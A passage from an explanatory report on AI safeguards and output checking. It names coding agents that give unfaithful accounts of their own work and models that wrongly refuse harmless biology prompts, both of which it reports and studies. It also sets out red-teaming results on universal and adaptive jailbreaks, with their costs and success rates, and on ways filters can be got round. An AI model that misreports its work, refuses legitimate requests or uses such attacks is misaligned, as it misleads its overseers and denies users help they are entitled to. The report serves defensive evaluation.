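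| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Fuller estimate, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 | above $14,200 |

The average cost is what the team spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The fuller estimate models an attacker who needs only one:

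$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{candidates tried} \times \text{attempts per candidate}$$

This attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on 103, enough to tell a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. The fuller estimate also discounts near-copies of the same attack. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, it is $206, compared with $24 for the simple average. For Gemini, it is at least $300 in every domain. The ranking of the models is the same under both methods.

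The ranges for Grok and Gemini exclude biology, where the team found no universal jailbreak for either model. The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the technical results when it describes $58 as enough for an attack on Grok that drew harmful information from every domain. The biology result is consistent with Davies' observation that developers defend this domain hardest.

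The $14,200 figure is based on finding no successful attacks. If three in every 1,000 attacks of this kind worked, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Because the team found none, it can be fairly confident that working attacks are rarer than that, and can calculate the average cost of a search. A lucky attacker could pay less. The figure is identical for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, so it doesn't show which model is harder to break.

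More importantly, FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target. Two models withstood many known techniques, which is closer to passing a fixed test than to withstanding an adaptive attacker. FAR.AI had also attacked earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers at the company's invitation, so Anthropic may have already fixed some of the weaknesses that FAR.AI's toolkit targets. The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has that toolkit. They cover calls to the model, but not the attacker's skill or the risk of losing an account.

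Still, the gap between the models is far too large for these problems to explain. Timm and colleagues credit the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, was until recently fairly pessimistic about whether such defences could work.

FAR.AI has turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires that no known or easily discovered attack from this collection can reliably get usable help in the five domains. Other attacks may still work on a model that meets the standard, but a model that fails lacks defences that competitors have already publicly described and deployed. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the standard. Newer models have since replaced all four, and Gray Swan's figures suggest that the differences between developers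 persist, though a success rate per attempt can't be converted into the cost of a universal jailbreak.

### Anthropic's models under sustained pressure

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), first published in June and later extended to a newer model, seems to contradict FAR.AI. Franco ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models to pursue 7,826 harmful aims, from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child exploitation. Five judge models from different companies assessed each apparent success, and Franco counted it if at least four rated the answer harmful.

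The table combines two families of attack used against all three models: those that adapt to the model's replies and those that consist of a single persuasive attempt.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, at least one judge | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Success, at least four judges | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success, all five judges | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
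| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive success, when the model replied | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One-shot success, when the model replied | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 gave hundreds of harmful answers in Franco's test, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, because the two tests counted success differently. Franco let the attacker tailor an attack to each aim and counted every success separately. FAR.AI required one attack to work on at least 54 of 72 requests. Similarly, adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded on 11.4% of Franco's cybersecurity aims, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in the cyber domain or any other.

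The attacks' aims also differed. FAR.AI tested only weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have invested most, while many of Fable 5's failures in Franco's study involved subjects such as misinformation. The two studies' results for Fable 5 are consistent on cybersecurity, where Franco's adaptive attacks succeeded on only 0.6% of aims. They are also consistent on attacks that don't adapt: Franco made nearly 47,000 attempts with fixed disguises on each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and at most 0.2% succeeded. Franco didn't model the filters and monitoring of a finished product, which would lower the success rates.

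Franco concludes that even the best models are reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure. That is fair for an attacker who wants any kind of harmful output and has thousands of aims to try, but less fair for one with a particular aim, because the adaptive attack failed on 95% of aims against Fable 5. The judges' scores also don't establish how useful the successful answers were. The strictest judge accepted 20.0% of the apparent successes, and the most lenient accepted 66.5%.

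More troublingly, Fable 5.1 did much worse than Fable 5 against one-shot persuasion, even when Franco counted only attempts that drew a reply. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the difference, but a gap this wide suggests that an update can weaken a safeguard. An operator such as the pharmacy chain would need to retest after each model change.

### What refusals cost

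Some of Fable 5's advantage also comes from not replying. It gave no reply to 44% of the attempts, and when it did reply, the adaptive attack worked nearly as often as it did on Opus 4.8. A model that never answered would get a perfect score, so any measure of a safeguard should include over-refusal.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests models on harmful requests and on harmless ones about the same subjects. Its Safety Index averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on refusals. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, so it avoids cases where people disagree about what a model should refuse.

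The rate of false refusals depends on whose requests one counts. If the pharmacy chain's filter blocked 0.05% of its 10,000 daily answers, the rate of Anthropic's final system, it would block five a day. At 0.38%, it would block 38. But most of Anthropic's users never ask about anything close to biological weapons, so these averages understate how often the system wrongly refuses the people who do.

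SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports on 542 biology prompts written by subject experts, some dangerous and some harmless but close to the boundary. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts in October 2026. The figure rose to 57% in early November, a large improvement that still left more than four in ten harmless prompts unanswered. The change also shows that a hosted model can behave differently after release, so a developer's launch-day figures may soon be out of date.

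### Removing knowledge and releasing weights

Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that a jailbroken model can reveal less of it. This may do little to limit hacking, which relies on general programming skill that no developer wants to remove. It might work better for knowledge that ordinary work rarely requires, such as how to produce a particular weapon.

Filtering the training data also removes the knowledge for every user, including security staff who would use it for defence, whereas a provider can relax a filter on the deployed model for verified customers.

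Removal matters most for open-weight models, because the other safeguards are easy to strip from a downloaded copy. The developer can publish a repaired version but can't recall copies already downloaded. Davies has seen much less progress against attackers who can change the weights. Artificial Analysis tests open models without outer classifiers, the way a determined attacker would run them.

For such models, the relevant question is how much harm they could do with no safeguards. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to answer this by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the resulting model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk. The argument for releasing gpt-oss therefore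 depended on its limited capabilities and would not apply to a more capable model.

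## What output validation is and why no general check exists

Output validation is deciding, before anyone uses an output, whether it meets a stated requirement. Examples include a classifier that stops an answer about chemical weapons and a rule that rejects a dose interval with no number in it. The verdict depends on the output, the requirement and the source of truth used for the check. "Wait at least four hours between doses" passes if the requirement is agreement with the paracetamol leaflet. It fails if the answer must also give the daily maximum, and it might fail against next year's leaflet. Calling an answer "validated" therefore means little unless one also names the requirement and the source.

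Testing a model before release differs from validating its outputs because it estimates how often the model fails on a sample of questions. The pharmacy chain might learn from such a test that 2% of answers will be false, but not which 200 of today's 10,000. Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof to show that a program meets a precise specification. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives the example of a verified kernel, the core program of an operating system, and points out that a proof about one system isn't a procedure for judging every other program.

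### From valid format to safe advice

Requirements get harder to check as the source of truth gets harder to consult.

| Requirement | Pharmacy example | Source of truth | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid format | The interval is a number followed by "hours" | A format rule | The number may be wrong |
| Code that passes tests | A script gives the right refill date in 200 test cases | The tests | Cases that nobody tested |
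| Claim supported by a document | The leaflet states this interval | The leaflet | The leaflet may be wrong or out of date |
| Claim true of the world | The interval is medically correct | Any good evidence | The advice may not suit this customer |
| Advice safe for this person | This customer can take another dose now | Medical evidence plus the customer's health, other medicines and doses so far | Whatever the customer hasn't disclosed |

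The order is rough. Checking that Paris is the capital of France is easier than checking whether a 300-page contract supports a claim about it.

A program can check with certainty, in one pass, whether text follows format rules or contains banned phrases. Tests of code are also automatic, but they don't check what a coding agent tells its user about the code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 435 of agents' reports on their own work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of them. One agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", but the saved code used a "Load more" button to fetch more entries.

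Cited documents don't always support the claims attached to them. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, found that readers couldn't verify 10% to 20% of claims from the sources cited. One report gave February 2024 as the end date of a British investigation into Amazon, but the government page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Another gave the correct price for Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, $35 billion, but cited a web page that had never existed.

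*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks truth directly, using an agent that searches the web for evidence on each factual claim in a report, whether or not the report cites a source. The agent marks each claim right, wrong or unknown. The "unknown" label is needed because a failed search doesn't show that a claim is false. The best of nine commercial research systems had 82.3% of its statements marked right, and its other statements were a mixture of wrong and unknown.

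### Whether a checker must know the answer

Judging an answer seems to require knowing the right one. If so, when a model makes a mistake because it lacks the relevant knowledge, a similar model can't catch it, and the checker must be one that has that knowledge.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested whether models can recognise facts that they can't yet state. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and repeatedly measured both abilities. The models consistently learned to tell the true version of a fact from a false one before they could state it. Further training on unrelated facts also damaged recall more than recognition. A model can therefore be useful for checking facts even when it knows too little to produce them.

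When a fact was too rare in the training data, models learned neither to state it nor to check it. Basketball scores from around 2013 were an intermediate case: GPT-5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time, accepted it 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. More reasoning didn't close the gap between stating and checking. A second model from another company isn't a fully independent source. On stock-market prices, where OpenAI's and Google's models each scored above 90%, their remaining errors coincided at over twice the rate expected by chance.

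Facts that change are a particular problem for a checker that relies on memory. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an old fact with a new one in the training text, the models produced only the new version but accepted both as true. If the minimum interval between doses of a medicine rose from four hours to six, such a checker might accept either figure. Checking against the current leaflet would be more reliable.

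*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains why checking an answer can be easier than generating one. Anyone with a checker can generate an answer by proposing candidates until one passes, so the difference in difficulty is the work of searching. A perfect checker of birthdays would reveal anybody's birthday within 366 tries, so it must in effect already contain the birthdays. There are far too many candidate proofs to try this way, but once someone has written a proof in a formal language, a program can check each step against fixed rules without knowing how to find the proof. Looking up a product code in a database is also an easy check, but the assistant could have done the same lookup before answering.

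Ordinary written mathematics is a less certain case. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that three models were more accurate at judging the steps of their own solutions than at producing them. However, a checker that accepted every step would agree with the human graders on every correct step and no others, so its accuracy would equal the share of steps the model got right. The result shows that the models rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones, but it doesn't show that they were reliable.

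According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), most research finds checking easier than generating, but one study found models were better at writing statements of what a program should do than at telling which of those statements were correct. Answer keys also tend to be incomplete. If a key contains only "at least four hours", a checker that looks for an exact match will reject "no sooner than four hours". In creative work, where no exact check exists, choosing the output that a checker ranks highest raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee it.

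### Many claims in one output

A long text gives a model many chances to be wrong. If each claim is right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the probability that all $n$ claims are right is

$$P(\text{all right}) = p^n$$

If each claim has a 99% chance of being right, a five-claim answer is entirely right 95% of the time, but a 50-claim report is entirely right only 61% of the time. For 95% of 50-claim reports to be entirely right, each claim would need about a 99.9% chance of being right.

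A checker's mistakes compound too. If it wrongly flags 1% of true claims, it will raise at least one false alarm on 39% of 50-claim reports that contain no errors.

It is fair to treat errors within a single text as independent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and checked every fact. An error made an error in the next fact slightly more likely, with a correlation of about 0.1, and had no significant effect after that. The team also changed facts in each opening sentence, such as a birth date, and had the model continue. Accuracy in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and later sentences were no worse overall.

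The formula's other assumption, that $p$ stays the same, held less well. Accuracy fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to the model running out of the facts it can state most reliably and turning to less certain ones. Longer texts are therefore riskier than they would be at a fixed error rate.

Errors cluster in some texts, however. The 435 work reports by coding agents contained at least 319 unfaithful claims, or 0.73 per report. If these had been spread at random over reports of equal length, at most 48% of the reports would have had none. The actual share was 63%, while 13% of the reports had three or more. Estimating the share of flawless reports from an average error rate per claim can therefore give too low a figure.

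Compounding is a strong reason not to expect long outputs to be perfect, but some are still usable. One wrong date in the background section of a report may not matter. The pharmacy assistant can also avoid much of the problem by giving short answers.

### Harm that no single output shows

The advice to wait four hours between doses of paracetamol may be true and still harm a customer who is also taking a cold remedy that contains it. A checker that receives only the answer can't detect this risk.

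In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading models and had another model, o3, rate the safety of the advice from 1 to 7. Without any description of the user, the advice scored about 5, or "safe". When o3 also read a profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same advice scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Adding up to five personal details to the questions did not fully close this gap, whether the details were ones users said they would mention or ones professionals considered important.

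Human experts didn't validate o3's ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it occurred for all three models and in both subjects. A checker for the pharmacy would need access to the customer's record and would still miss a remedy bought elsewhere.

Harm can also come from combining outputs, as when a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues point out in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that if the user asks for the parts in separate conversations, even a filter that judged each output perfectly would miss the harm.

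Permitted pieces pose a risk only if the user knows how to put them together and they supply something the user lacks. For example, any forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but someone who can arrange them in the right order already knows the text. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring, which can cover more than one output.

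### Learning to detect hallucinations from true statements

Several theorems rule out certain general checks. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* whether a program can learn to detect hallucinations from correct examples alone.

Let $K$ be the set of true statements and $G$ the set of statements a model can produce. The model hallucinates unless $G \subseteq K$. A detector must decide whether the model hallucinates. It has a list of candidate worlds, each with its own set of true statements, but the list doesn't show which world is real. The detector receives true statements from the real world one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether a statement is true in a given candidate world, and whether the model could produce it. It succeeds if, after some finite time,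 its verdict is right and stays right.

Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can always succeed only if a learner could identify the real world from the same examples. In the proof, the learner first discards every candidate world that lacks a statement it has seen. Any wrong world that remains contains all the true statements plus some false ones. The learner then runs the detector on each remaining world as if it were a model's output, and the detector flags those with false statements.

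Such learning often fails. Suppose a company numbers its products from 1 upwards, and a model claims that every number belongs to a product. The detector sees only numbers that are in use. If they stop at 500, the model is wrong, but the detector can't rule out that 501 will still appear. It could declare the model wrong after a long wait. But if the numbers never end and new ones arrive slowly enough, it will make that mistake again and again. (The paper's own example, in which each world consists of the multiples of some number, is a slip. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen eventually identifies the world.)

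Checking is harder than generating in this setting. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm works for any countable list of languages, but *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) explains that a learner can identify the true language only in very restricted families. A generator can limit itself to a safe subset of outputs, while a detector has to judge everything the model might produce.

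Detection becomes possible if experts also supply statements labelled as false, because the detector can then wait until it finds one that the model would produce. This works for every countable list of worlds, although the theorem gives no limit on how many labels are needed.

The theorem also concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, a broader question than whether one answer is false. To judge one answer, a detector could reject it until it appeared among the true examples. Its verdict would eventually be right, but it would reject every true statement it hadn't yet seen. A pharmacy that checks answers against a leaflet avoids this problem because it doesn't have to work out the truth from examples.

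Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that the diagonal argument for the inevitability of hallucination also applies to a second model added to correct the first. But the argument is a weak guide to how either model performs on real questions.

### Filters outside the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that can't see inside the model they protect. Its main theorem assumes that some cryptographic puzzles can't be solved without a set amount of computing time. If such puzzles exist, then for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on the model having enough time to uncover a meaning that the filter lacks the time to find.

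The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that any deployed model is one, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may be contrived. They extend the result to stronger filters, but only for models that collaborate with the attacker. The main theorem doesn't cover a filter with as much computing time as the model, or one that reads the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does. The theorem also requires a large variety of harmless prompts, so it wouldn't apply to a pharmacy assistant that accepted only a short list of questions.

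Their theorem on output filters covers even filters with more computing power than the model. For any model, there is another whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. But the proof uses a measure of harm chosen to make the result hold, and neither the model nor the filter can consult this measure while running. This situation may resemble advice whose consequences nobody can foresee, but not a dose interval that a checker can compare with the medicine's leaflet.

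Glukhov and colleagues reach a starker result for filters that see only the output. They assume that a model can rewrite text in any reversible code, and that encoded forbidden text is still forbidden if the recipient can decode it. Any permitted text could then be an encoding of forbidden text, so a filter that doesn't know which codes the recipient can read must block everything or nothing. This strict result doesn't apply to a filter that also reads the request, like Anthropic's exchange classifier. A product can also avoid unexpected outputs by giving only pre-approved answers, but this makes it considerably less useful.

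### Rules that no program can decide

Amer and colleagues ask when a filter can be perfect, meaning that it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when the rule for what is forbidden is decidable, so that some program can always determine whether a text breaks it. Such a program is itself a perfect filter. Conversely, anyone with a perfect filter can determine whether any text breaks the rule by searching for a prompt that produces the text, then running the filter on the prompt and text together.

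Many rules about behaviour are undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly judge every case. Suppose the pharmacy forbids any program that would ever delete a patient record. For any program, we can write a second one that runs the first and deletes a record only if the first finishes. A perfect filter's verdict on the second program would therefore show whether the first finishes, but Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for every program. For such a rule, every filter gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many texts. A filter that lets nothing forbidden through must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

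Those infinitely many errors could still be rare. For any pattern of use and any tolerance $\delta > 0$, some finite set of texts accounts for more than $1 - \delta$ of the outputs. A filter could pass the permitted texts in that set and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden text through, and it would wrongly block a permitted one with a probability below $\delta$. The theorem doesn't provide a way to build this filter, but the filter's existence means that undecidability alone sets no minimum average error rate.

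If a model must stop after a maximum number of tokens, a perfect filter exists in principle because the model has only finitely many possible outputs, but no general method can construct the filter from the length limit. Restricting the programs is more practical. If every program must finish within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text, a checker can run it safely in isolation and observe what it does.

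For rules about meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend setting a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary, instead of demanding that a system never produce a certain kind of output. Where a rule must hold without exception, they suggest controlling actions. A monitor that intercepts every action before it happens can block each attempt to delete a patient record without predicting what the program will do. This works only if someone has listed the harmful actions and the monitor misses none of them. Such a monitor can't protect a customer from a false sentence about paracetamol, because the harm lies in the text itself, which the checker has to judge before the customer reads it.

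## Automatic checkers and their errors

A checker that judges answers before customers read them can miss a wrong answer or flag a right one. Suppose the pharmacy chain's checker catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of right ones. On a day with 10,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, the checker would sort them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |
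| Right answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All answers | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only about one flag in four points to a real error. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a 5% false-alarm rate produces three times as many flags as the errors do. If $w$ is the share of answers that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong answers the checker catches and $f$ the share of right answers it flags, then

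$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{c\,w}{c\,w + f(1-w)}$$

For half the flags to be real, the chain would need to cut $f$ from 5% to about 1.6%. With a better model, an even smaller share of the flags would be real. If only 50 answers a day were wrong, the same checker would catch 40 of them, and just 7% of its flags would be real. The checker would still be useful. In the original example, 2% of all answers are wrong, but only 0.4% of those it lets through are.

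Most checkers give each answer a score for how likely it is to be wrong, and flag answers that score above a threshold the operator chooses. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. To compare checkers without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect checker.

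### Asking the same question ten times

A model that lacks a fact will often give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The model sometimes names the right form of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Their checker measures this variation in three steps.

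1. The model answers the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. A language model sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Four hours" and "Leave four hours between doses" therefore count as one answer.
3. A program computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

If $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$, the simplest version of the formula is

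$$SE = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Suppose that seven of the pharmacy assistant's ten answers give a minimum interval of four hours, two give six hours and one gives two hours. Then

$$SE = -(0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33 = 1.16 \text{ bits}$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of $-1 \times \log_2 1 = 0$ bits, and ten answers with ten different meanings would have 3.32 bits. If the chain flags anything above 1 bit, it will flag this question, even though most of the answers are right.

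The formula uses only the sizes of the groups. If all ten answers were "two hours", the entropy would be zero, just as it would be for ten correct answers, and the false answer would pass. More samples wouldn't help if the model kept giving the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the method for arbitrary errors, not for errors a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently.

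Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed over exact wordings. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are now old. The grouping step can also cause false alarms, as when a model gave both "1998" and "1 October 1998" as a launch date and the checker treated them as different answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) replaces the strict groups with partial membership, so an answer can belong mostly to one group and partly to another. This makes the score less sensitive to noisy judgments about meaning, but it still indicates certainty when a model gives ten identical answers.

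Errors of this kind, which *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls "stubborn hallucinations", are common enough to matter. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) sampled ten answers per question from Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and found that all ten were identical for about 12% of its hallucinations.

They then retrained three small models to vary their wording, hoping that a model without firm knowledge would vary its meaning too. Across three sets of questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 before retraining and from 0.70 to 0.84 with the best version of the method for each case. The largest gain was from 0.73 to 0.84, but ordinary retraining without the varied wording had already brought that model to 0.80, so the varied wording added only 0.04.

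Long answers are harder to check this way. Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measure the entropy of new answers to those questions. But a false claim can make later false claims look more certain. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that in four small Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on fabrications that immediately followed the first in a run than on the first itself. These later fabrications were nearly four times as numerous. Once a model has written that a person studied in Lyon, for instance, it may name the same invented professor every time. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found much weaker links between successive errors in GPT-4o's biographies, so the size of this effect probably depends on the model.

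Cost is another drawback. Ten samples for each of 10,000 answers means 100,000 extra generations a day, before any comparison of meanings.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe like the one in Anthropic's jailbreak defences can also look for hallucinations while the model is writing. In its simplest form, it turns the activity at a token, a list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$, into an estimated probability that the token belongs to a fabrication:

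$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained such probes on text in which a stronger model with web search had marked each name, date, citation and similar detail as supported or not. Their better version also adjusts the model itself by a small amount, which makes fabrications easier to detect but can slightly change what the model writes.

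On health questions that the probes hadn't seen in training, this version caught 71% of the details marked as fabricated in Llama-3.3-70B's answers, while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. Semantic entropy caught 26% at the same false-alarm rate. Its AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.91 for the probes.

Those rates apply to single details. If they applied to whole answers, the pharmacy's probe would catch 142 of the 200 wrong answers and flag 980 correct ones. But each detail in an answer is another chance for a false alarm. If false alarms were independent, the probe would flag 41% of correct answers with five details. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for high-stakes use.

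*Detection Without Correction* (2026), by contrast, found that a model's confidence in its output, measured by its token probabilities, detected hallucinations better than probes did in every tested model with more than 410 million parameters. Its prompts and training data differed from Obeso and colleagues', so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a probe's accuracy in one setting is a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

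Probes also have trouble detecting false relations between real things. Paracetamol is a real medicine and two hours is an ordinary interval, so when a statement wrongly connects them, there may be no invented detail to find.

A more basic problem is that a probe may detect whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use that association to say correctly that he studied there, or falsely that he was born there. To separate such errors from plain guesses, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the question. If this changed the model's prediction a lot, they attributed the false answer to a learned association with the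 subject.

In Llama-3-8B, probes separated guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. For errors based on an association, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.69, and the probability of the answer's tokens detected them no better than chance. The model's internal activity during these errors largely overlapped with its activity during correct recall.

Association errors were also more common for well-known subjects, making up about 29% of the errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers and about 1% on those with the fewest. The model made fewer errors overall on popular subjects, but those errors were harder to detect. A probe might therefore work better on questions about a rare medicine than on questions about paracetamol, which the chain's customers ask about far more often.

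### Checking each claim against a source

Semantic entropy and probes estimate from the model's behaviour whether it is wrong. A checker can instead compare the answer with evidence. FActScore and a similar method called SAFE do this in three steps: they split the text into separate claims, retrieve evidence for each one, and use a language model to check whether the evidence supports the claim. This can catch an error that the model repeats confidently, because even if it answers "two hours" ten times, the checker compares that answer with the leaflet.

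Each step can fail. Splitting can remove a condition, so that "If you have liver disease, ask a pharmacist before taking this" becomes "Ask a pharmacist before taking this". The search may return the leaflet for a different product. The language model may misread the right leaflet, and the leaflet may be out of date. If the assistant left out a warning, there is no claim to check.

Obeso and colleagues measured the accuracy of the search-based checker they had used to label their training data. They rewrote 100 Wikipedia passages and planted 904 errors in them. The checker, built on Claude Sonnet 4, caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the details they hadn't changed. Its catch rate almost matches that of the pharmacy's imaginary checker, but its false-alarm rate is three times as high. If these rates held for whole answers, the chain would get about 161 correct flags and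 1,548 false ones a day.

The chain has an easier task in one respect, because it can check answers against a short leaflet instead of the whole web. Newer models may also do better than Claude Sonnet 4. But the test passages were about subjects that Wikipedia covers, for which evidence should be easy to find. The method is also slow, since one sentence can contain many claims and each may need several searches. Obeso and colleagues built their probes partly to avoid this delay.

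Many products already retrieve documents before they answer, which reduces errors. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions about American rivers. The model answered 50.1% correctly from memory and 89.5% when the system retrieved relevant passages, although the second test included more questions. Answers still need to be checked after retrieval, since about one in ten was wrong even with the passages.

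Legal research tools show the same pattern. Ackermann and Emanuilov cite a Stanford study by Magesh and co-authors, who found that commercial tools with retrieval hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases, despite industry claims that such systems were "hallucination-free". Those products are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly historical. Newer tests such as Harvey LAB-AA, which grades legal work against a set of documents, measure something different, so they can't show how far the rate has fallen. Lawyers who use these tools still have reason to check the cited cases.

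### Withholding doubtful claims

An operator can also use a checker's scores to decide which answers to leave out. Obeso and colleagues tried this with short factual questions. Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of them and got fewer than 30% of those attempts right. When the system stopped any answer whose probe score passed a threshold, a larger share of the remaining answers was right. But reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

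Their threshold came with no guarantee about how many errors would remain. Conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques, set a threshold that provides such a guarantee. For example, the pharmacy might want at least 99.5% of its answers to contain no false claim.

1. Pharmacists take 999 past answers at random, split them into claims and mark each claim true or false. A checker gives every claim a confidence score between 0 and 1.
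2. For each answer, a program finds the highest score of any false claim. This is the answer's cut-off, because withholding every claim at or below it would leave only true ones. An answer with no false claims has a cut-off of 0.
3. The program sorts the 999 cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the 995th as the threshold.
4. In each new answer, the system withholds every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

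The guarantee comes from a simple symmetry. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 999, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all of them are sorted. There is therefore at least a 99.5% chance that it is no higher than the threshold, in which case the system withholds every false claim in the answer. In general, with $n$ labelled answers and a tolerated failure rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the cut-off in place

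$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The proof doesn't require the checker's scores to be any good, but poor scores make the guarantee expensive. At a 2% error rate, about 20 of the 999 answers contain a false claim, and the threshold is the fifth-highest cut-off. If five of those answers contain stubborn falsehoods with a confidence of 0.99, the threshold will be at least 0.99, and the system will withhold nearly everything it says.

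A weaker guarantee can add nothing. If the chain required only 95%, the threshold would almost certainly be zero, because about 98% of answers already contain no false claims.

The guarantee is also an average over all questions. The assistant could meet it while failing on 5% of questions about rare medicines, if those were a small enough share of the total. If the chain changes its model, or a new product brings different questions, the old answers no longer represent the new ones and the guarantee lapses. The guarantee depends, too, on the pharmacists having marked the claims correctly.

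### Proving that an answer follows the rules

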